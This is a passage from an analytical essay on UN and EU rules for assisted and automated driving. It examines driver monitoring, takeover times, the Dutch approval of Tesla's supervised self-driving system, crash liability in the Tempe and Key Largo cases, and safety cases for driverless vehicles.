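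The regulation does not specify how many seconds the driver must have to use these controls. Manufacturers must design the system so that its actions, including its failures, remain controllable, taking account of the driver's potential reaction time "as relevant to the situation". For example, they can limit how sharply the car steers. The approval authority then assesses the design. The time allowed for the driver to react is therefore recorded in the manufacturer's documents, which a driver or an injured pedestrian is unlikely to see.

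### Hands-off driving and manoeuvres begun by the car

Regulation 171 distinguishes three ways to begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The driver may command it, the system may propose it and wait for confirmation, or the system may begin it after giving notice. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is a gate in the first two cases and a switch in the third. The car stays in its lane if the driver misses a proposal, but changes lanes if the driver misses a notice. The system should give notice at least three seconds before the manoeuvre, but only "where possible".

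The original text mentioned manoeuvres begun by the system but left most of the rules for them blank. The first amendments, the 01 series, filled in some of these rules and became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the two main changes as allowing such manoeuvres and letting systems omit requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Both changes apply only on motorways, and a lane change begun by the system still requires hands on the wheel, according to *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer to win approval in Germany for a hands-off system under the regulation.

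A draft 02 series goes further by allowing the car to begin manoeuvres, including overtaking, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel everywhere else, including city streets, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). When the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft in January 2026, China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and did not aim to correct safety deficiencies. Norway also warned that the additions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

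The working party nevertheless sent the draft to WP.29 for a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object before an amendment binds them, so even if WP.29 adopted the text that month, it could not take effect before late December.

A proposed supplement to the 01 series would also go beyond the definition of a motorway, letting cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists the features of such a road, including two or more lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level junctions or crossings. Norway asked what safety benefit the new category would bring.

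### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes on ordinary roads. RDW stated that a car with the system is not self-driving, and that the driver remains responsible and must always remain in control. RDW had examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half. According to Electrek (2026), the programme included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track tests.

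The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on an exception. *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (heise) explains that Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules lets a member state approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, where drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they stay attentive. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) objected that an EU vote could extend hands-off driving to cities and rural roads across Europe. Even the draft 02 series would require hands on the wheel on those roads. The exception therefore appears to let one national authority move ahead of the UN rules on the point UN negotiators had treated most cautiously.

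Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers soon called misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). RDW denied that the data had misled it. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW assessed data from cars driven in Europe and collected its own. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that RDW's experts re-ran Tesla's analysis and that RDW reported 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident.

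The comparison with recent Teslas that lack the system is sensible, since newer cars are safer than average. The 24 million kilometres are weaker evidence than they seem. At five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, roughly the Dutch rate, ordinary traffic would cause about 0.12 deaths over that distance, so a system several times as dangerous could easily have caused none so far.

In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a lower margin for speeding. The system may now exceed the speed limit by 10 per cent, down from 50, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In a 50 km/h zone, this reduces its maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that by 1 December RDW had still recorded no incident that required it to intervene.

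According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU governments may vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026, and Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". The new name fits the driver's legal position better. A US congressman has asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) also reports that Tesla had asked to keep the safety file behind the European approval sealed. The films show that some drivers get past the monitoring, though not how common sleeping at the wheel is.

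### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to check that the automation works. They also leave the operator the situations they did not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and the operator's skills fade from lack of use. An alarm can help an inattentive operator, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm failed, a question that also applies to a camera that watches a driver's eyes.

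Her claim about attention drew on Norman Mackworth's wartime research, which began with radar operators who missed signals late in their watch. Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, so the experiment cannot show how quickly a driver's attention fades. But the better an assistance system drives, the fewer events require anything of the driver.

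In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues report three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes while following another car. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system did not react. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

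The sample was only 76 drivers, so the true share who would crash is uncertain, perhaps between a fifth and two-fifths, and people may feel safer on a test track than on a motorway. But the experiment is directly relevant to Regulation 171, because drivers who crashed could have satisfied both of its physical tests.

In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied the ordinary driving of 14 volunteers. Each had a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's earlier assistance system, for a month. Over about 12,000 miles, the cars issued 3,858 warnings about attention. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and the warnings escalated less often as the weeks passed. The researchers took this as evidence that reminders change behaviour, but they also found that drivers adapted to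 the reminders so that they could do other things in between. The sample was too small to represent all drivers, and the cars checked for force on the wheel rather than gaze. Still, the study shows that responding to a warning and supervising the road are separate skills, and that drivers practise the first far more often.

### Who took the blame in Tempe and Key Largo

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running experimental automated driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which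 Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

A warning of 0.2 seconds is too short for any human to use, but an attentive person might have avoided the collision without one. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was about 109 metres from the collision point when it first detected Herzberg. At that speed, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could have stopped in about 56 metres. Vasquez was looking down at a phone, as she had for about a third of the trip.

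The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation produces. Months before the crash, the company had reduced its crews from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

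A Florida jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, was solely at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

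In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury accepted that McGee had failed in his duty as a driver but still held Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings. The outcome differs from Tempe partly because a civil jury can split fault in this way, while a criminal court must decide whether the particular person on trial committed an offence.

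### The moral crumple zone and the case for monitoring

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to users of AI agents. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human. Control has moved to the machine and its designers, but the public and the courts still look for the person at the controls.

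Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a panel light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in a confusing situation. Both crews made mistakes, but Elish objects that "human error" became the main explanation for failures that designers and managers had helped to produce.

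The Tempe crash fits the argument only partly, because Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and was watching her phone. Uber's decisions made such a lapse more likely and removed protections that might have caught it, yet only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. The drivers on Victor's test track fit the argument better, because they met the monitoring requirements and still crashed. On a public road, the initial legal blame would probably have fallen on them.

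Supporters of monitoring can reply that these are arguments for better equipment. Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez but no system that warned her when she looked away. Under limits like those in Regulation 171, repeated glances at a phone would have triggered warnings, and long ones would have led the car to stop. The limits could also be stricter, since a car that can detect a five-second glance can detect a two-second one. People predictably fail to follow an instruction to pay attention, and this kind of monitoring helps them follow it. It also gives the manufacturer a duty, so a court can ask whether the company allowed the lapse to continue.

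The reply is convincing for phone use and sleep, which a camera can detect, but it doesn't address the driver who sees the obstacle and waits for the car to brake. An approval authority could measure that problem by repeating Victor's experiment with each new system, using ordinary drivers and a staged failure. It could refuse approval if too many drivers hit the object, though it would have to decide where to set the limit.

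## The UN lane keeping regulation and control defined as readiness to take over

Under Regulation 171, a driver must keep watching the road. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, was the first UN rule for cars that do not need the driver to watch the road. The person in the driving seat becomes a fallback user. They may do something else if national traffic law permits, but must take over when the car sends a transition demand. If nobody responds, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally by stopping.

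The regulation dates from June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it. Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* describes it as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation, the level on the car industry's scale at which a person need not watch but must be ready to take over. The original version covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, a speed that on a motorway usually means heavy traffic. WP.29 added trucks and buses in November 2021. In June 2022 it raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). That source's summaries of the next four supplements mention no change to the time for taking over.

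The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) confines these systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it might reach the hard shoulder before it stops. The introduction describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle".

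### An available driver

Regulation 157 requires the driver to be available rather than attentive. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond. If the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than one second, the car must issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over the driving.

For the third check, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds have shown that the driver is available. The examples in the text are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. None of them requires the driver to look at the road. A person reading a novel blinks and turns pages, so may count as available.

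When the signs are missing, the car must warn the driver at once and send a transition demand if the warning has lasted 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after passing both checks, the rules allow 30 seconds before the car detects this and 15 seconds of warning, and the car must then normally wait at least 10 more seconds before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h it covers about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A camera that detects closed eyes could react much sooner. The system keeps driving in the meantime, so the delay does harm only if the road ahead requires a human driver.

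### The ten seconds

The regulation requires the car to send the transition demand early enough to give "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but it does not fix how long a person has to take over. The manufacturer must demonstrate to the technical service, the body that tests the vehicle, that the time is sufficient. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a brief jerk of the brakes.

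At least ten seconds must normally pass between the demand to take over and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre. During that time the system must keep driving, though it may slow down. The car then turns on its hazard lights and is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At a constant 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop if it brakes at that limit. At 130 km/h, the distances are 361 and 163 metres, or 524 metres in total.

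These distances matter most for what the regulation calls planned events, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. The car must send the demand early enough to stop before the event even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down first. A car with a map and a known route can do this easily.

When the car detects an unplanned event, it must send the demand. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Worsening rain may leave the driver a minute to take over. A load that lands 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h leaves less than three seconds, regardless of any wording about sufficient time.

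After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may then no longer meet the regulation's requirements, and obliges it only to "aim at" a safe transition back to the driver.

### Hazards that only the machine can handle

Regulation 157 also sets how far ahead the car must be able to detect objects. Those ranges can be compared with the ten seconds.

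| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to reach an object at that range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Distance needed to stop at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 130 m |
| Time left before such braking must begin | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |

A car whose sensors barely meet the minimum would reach a stationary obstacle long before the ten seconds are up. At 130 km/h, it has to start braking within about half a second of detecting the obstacle, or brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for stopping behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane, at any operating speed.

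It must also cope with a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, and with many vehicles that cut in. For a cut-in, the test depends on the time to collision, meaning how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle's tyre is 30 centimetres inside the lane,

time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

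If the other car is 40 km/h slower, the threshold is about 1.3 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into the road in plain view, but at higher speeds it need only have ways of making a collision less likely.

When braking below 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes, at full force if necessary, and may swerve. It may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about its surroundings and the swerve is at least as safe as braking. The driver sees a visual signal, but the manoeuvre does not require a human decision. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

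The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful human driver as guidance for judging which collisions are preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. These figures assume an attentive driver, so the system has to match a standard that the person in the driving seat, who may be reading, has little chance of meeting.

### When steering or braking counts as an override

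Drivers can switch the system off with a dedicated control or override it with the wheel and pedals. The driver's steering overrides the system's once it exceeds "a reasonable threshold", which must include a force and a duration and must vary with signs of the driver's attention. Regulation 171 specifies 50 newtons, but this regulation gives no number, so each manufacturer proposes thresholds and justifies them to the technical service.

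Braking harder than the system, or holding a stopped car in place, overrides the automatic control of speed. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but only if the system still meets its other requirements. If the driver is holding the wheel, braking or accelerating also switches the whole system off. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the car must keep steering and send a transition demand. This rule is sensible because otherwise braking could leave nobody steering.

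During a transition demand, the driver can end automated driving just by taking hold of the wheel, if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors. The car must not then switch to ordinary lane-keeping assistance, because the driver might mistake it for continued automation. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay on.

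According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time". Under the detailed rules, however, the car may reduce or suppress any steering or pedal input that would itself create an imminent risk of collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has gone. If a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, for example, the car may override the driver by cancelling the movement. This probably saves lives, since a driver who has just looked up from a film is a poor judge of which way to swerve.

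The car must record every suppressed input, along with transition demands, overrides and emergency manoeuvres. These records give courts evidence that they lacked in older cases about who was driving. But the timestamps only have to be accurate to within one second, which is coarse when a whole handover may take three.

### How quickly people take over

The largest body of evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a take-over request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

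Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average. Regulation 157 requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or games when it sends a transition demand, but national traffic law governs phones in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where a takeover may be urgent. Adding a sound or a vibration cut the takeover time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual request. This supports the regulation's rule on warnings, although few studies tested it directly.

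Drivers also took longer to take over when they were given more time. The highest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. Long takeover times therefore do not prove that people are incapable of acting sooner, and a short time may be a sign of panic.

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, so an average of 2.72 seconds does not show that ten seconds is enough. The published averages also left out participants who never responded. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took over with no urgent hazard ahead. They needed 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warned that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe, and nearly all the studies they analysed used simulators.

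*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes the result for the older drivers. Experimenters had recommended allowing 5 to 15 seconds between the takeover request and the point that the automation cannot handle. From a selection of these experiments, Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers needed an average of 8.65 seconds, with 2.65 to take over and 6 to deal with the situation. On that evidence, ten seconds is reasonable for a typical driver but leaves a margin of little more than a second.

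They conclude that no fixed period can suit everyone and propose that the car adjust the time it gives to the driver and the road. A longer period is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Regulation 157 allows such a design because its ten seconds are a minimum, but the car could give a slow driver more time only if it detected the problem sooner.

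Recent experiments still give drivers fairly little time to take over. Two 2025 papers from Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describe simulator experiments with the same basic design. In the first, the car travelled at 100 km/h while participants did a memory task, and the request to take over came when a crash site lay 7 seconds ahead. Each participant experienced nine takeovers, with each request 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. The second paper adds that participants were instructed to take over immediately.

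This design lets researchers compare tasks and traffic conditions, but it prepares participants unusually well for a takeover. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. On a real motorway, the first demand may come an hour into a drive, or after months without one. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests reminders combining smell and sound, comes somewhat closer to real conditions by having participants first sit through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Its participants had no other task, though, so it cannot show how someone absorbed in a film would respond.

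### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the traffic

Researchers disagree about what counts as taking over. Liang and colleagues distinguish the moment when a driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel, from the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually detect that input when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. Drivers take about the same time to become physically ready in very different situations, probably because the response is close to a reflex. In *Highly automated driving*, another simulator study, drivers had 8 seconds and could regain control just by pushing a button on the wheel.

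Understanding the traffic takes longer. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Other work found that people needed about 8 seconds to notice a hidden or developing hazard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study by Tan and Zhang in which drivers' awareness of the situation was best when the takeover request came 16 to 30 seconds ahead.

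Twenty seconds is too strict a standard for many takeovers, because a driver can brake behind one car without knowing the speed of every other. It is closer to right for a lane change at 130 km/h, where safety depends on the speed of a car coming up from behind. At 130 km/h, a driver who steers after 2.7 seconds has travelled 98 metres. In 20 seconds the car travels 722 metres, twice as far as in the ten-second minimum.

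Evidence from real roads suggests that danger can keep growing after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

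These cars had driver assistance, so their drivers were supposed to be watching, and most chose when to intervene. Some narrowing is also inevitable, because a car closing on another keeps doing so until its brakes take effect. The study therefore cannot measure how fallback users would perform, but it suggests that safety assessments should not stop at the moment of disengagement, even when drivers have been watching the traffic.

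Under Regulation 157, the handover can be complete as soon as the driver holds the wheel and looks ahead, with no minimum time for that look. A conscientious person who responds two seconds into the ten for which the system would have kept driving gives up the remaining eight, and becomes the driver before they are likely to know what surrounds the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design* makes a related point about experiments, calling takeover time "informative but incomplete" because fast responses can come with abrupt braking and smaller margins. A safer rule might keep the system driving until the person had watched the road for several seconds, unless they deliberately overrode it.

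### Whether readiness is still control

Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the human does nothing, a case the traffic conventions leave open. The rule therefore does not depend on people staying alert through long periods when nothing requires them to, and Bainbridge and Mackworth gave good reasons to doubt that they can. But if the car can handle both an obstacle and a person who never responds, it is unclear what that person controls.

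For planned events, the fallback user can be compared to a ship's captain asleep in a cabin. The captain is still in command because a competent officer has the watch and can wake them in time for the decisions that need them. Similarly, the car drives until the person takes over. It helps for the person to take over because a minimum risk manoeuvre can otherwise end with the car stopped in a motorway lane. The regulation requires the safest stopping place achievable in the circumstances, but with heavy traffic alongside, that may be the lane the car is already in.

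After a severe failure, the system may be unable to drive properly, and the person may have to take over at once, without the usual ten seconds. Regulation 157 therefore relies most on human control when it guarantees the least time to take over. Manufacturers can reduce the risk with duplicate brakes and steering, and the regulation treats such failures as very rare. This makes the arrangement tolerable as engineering, but it does not give the person any more control when a failure occurs.

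Regulators and engineers make the decisions that matter in a sudden hazard before it occurs. Regulators set the permitted roads, the maximum speed and the detection ranges, and engineers decide how the car will brake within those limits. These advance limits apply however inattentive the driver is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would therefore lead more readily to the manufacturer and the approval authority than to the fallback user, who may know nothing about detection ranges.

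The regulation therefore gives the human the power to override the system and a duty to remain reachable, and it requires the machine to cope if the human fails. The power and the duty give the person real influence over a journey, but very little during an emergency manoeuvre. Calling the person the vehicle's controller at that moment would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish described.

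### The cars that used the rule

Few cars have used this arrangement. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW offered a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in its 7 Series from 2024.

Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. Press reports said BMW would also drop its system from the revised 7 Series. Both companies have put more effort into assistance systems that work on many more roads but need a driver to supervise them.

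## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving and vehicles without a driver

UN Regulation 157 depends on someone in the driving seat who can take over. A robotaxi or a driverless lorry may carry nobody who can do so. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which cover vehicles with and without such a person.

### One set of rules under two agreements

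Regulation 185 and GTR 26 have the same technical requirements, but they are separate texts because countries check vehicles in two ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale, and other participating countries accept that approval. GTR 26 was written for a 1998 agreement. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, belongs only to the 1998 agreement, as do China and Canada.

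A global technical regulation has no direct force in national law. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of it, and must give written reasons if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thought the United States would almost certainly not write the text into its regulations. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's delegate described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions.

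Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for GTR 26, and three abstained (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the formal notice, dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

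### What people in the vehicle may do

*Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that cites the UN text by paragraph, sets out three roles for people using an automated vehicle. A driver performs at least part of the driving, a fallback user must be ready to take over the driving, and a passenger is anyone else on board. The fallback user must be inside the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot fill that role with someone working remotely.

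*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated function, one that needs a fallback user and one that does not. If the fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the safe state in which a minimum risk manoeuvre ends. A vehicle with no fallback user must always reach that state without help.

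Users may ask the system to hand over the driving, but the request is not an override. Before the handover is complete, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control. The text is less clear about passengers in vehicles that need no fallback user. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take it to require a handover whenever anyone asked for one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they proposed that the system should begin a handover only if it finds the person available to drive. In Baum and Laux's terms, the machine would become the gate and the human would need its approval, which is plainly right when the passenger is drunk.

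A passenger who smells smoke, however, wants to get out rather than drive, and asking the vehicle to stop doesn't require a driving licence. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles distinguish a request to stop from a request to drive. They provide for an on-board operator who may request a minimum risk manoeuvre, change the stopping points or switch the system off, without driving.

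The same five proposers want to change how the handover works. The system would keep safe control until the handover ended, ease off gradually as the person took over, and step in again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. The person would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and show a suitable response to the handover, but would no longer have to touch the steering wheel. They could look at several relevant areas instead of just one. If time ran out before the handover was complete, the vehicle would normally stop itself, but it could carry on driving if the person had requested the handover.

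Another of their proposals concerns sudden failures, the weakest point of Regulation 157. If there were too little time for a safe handover, the car would have to stop itself rather than hand control to an unprepared person. These proposals are all requests for amendment. The adopted text doesn't even clearly define when a system-initiated handover starts, which matters if a court later has to decide who was driving.

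Stopping can also be dangerous. Canada has proposed listing a traffic lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of where the vehicle may come to rest, and some of these are far more dangerous than others. The engineering body SAE International observed in *ADS* (2026) that the draft rules on reporting a failed fallback did not cover a vehicle that stopped successfully in an unsafe place, or one that came into conflict with other road users on the way. The working group deferred part of this problem to its next phase, namely collisions to which the choice of stopping place may have contributed.

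### The safety case in place of a driver

The regulation replaces the driver's continuous judgement with four duties on the manufacturer. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the vehicle leaves service. It must also write a safety case for the automated driving system, test that system in several ways, and monitor it after sale.

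A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi can turn across oncoming traffic at night. It might argue that the sensors see approaching cars early enough, that the software waits for a sufficient gap, and that the car can abandon the turn if a sensor fails. It could support the first step with measurements from a test track, the second with a million simulated turns, and the third with tests that deliberately induce faults. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether the simulated motorcycles had working headlights.

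The manufacturer also has to describe in advance the conditions for which it designed the system, such as the roads, speeds, weather and lighting. The rest of the argument depends on these limits. The evidence comes from simulations and from tests on tracks and public roads. Regulators assess whether the simulations are credible and may demand demonstrations or further tests.

Few of the performance rules contain numbers. According to Sidley, the January draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid, but set no quantitative performance requirements. Regulation 157 does specify detection ranges and a formula for vehicles that cut in, but it covers one task on one kind of road. The drafters asked for a safety argument instead because nobody could write such numbers for everything a robotaxi might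 meet on every street, such as a burst water main or a running child.

Much depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case. Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan has raised a more fundamental problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer can still present test results for it, but the safety case will do little to explain why the car behaves well.

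### The competent and careful driver as a benchmark

Any remaining risk must not be "unreasonable", and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 also uses such a driver, as a model with fixed reaction times, but the draft guidance on the new texts treats the driver as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer may compare its system with a model driver, with the behaviour expected in a given situation, or with both, and must explain its choice. Under the guidance, no method is presumed better than the others.

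Crash statistics cannot settle the question before approval. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none over a distance d is e^(−rd). To be 95 per cent confident that a system's rate is below r, even with a spotless record, the manufacturer needs a distance at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

distance needed ≈ 3 ÷ r

At five deaths per billion kilometres, the rough Dutch figure used earlier, that comes to 600 million kilometres. A thousand cars each covering 300 kilometres a day would need about five and a half years. The true benchmark is harder to meet, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If a careful driver has half the average rate, the distance doubles to 1.2 billion kilometres, and a major software update during that time would make it unclear whether the earlier kilometres still count.

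Less serious events provide evidence sooner, which is why monitoring after sale is so important. The European Commission has tested warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means that given one crash and one ordinary stretch of driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The measure is useful, but it was tested on human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that following distance does not predict.

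### The person or company that national law names

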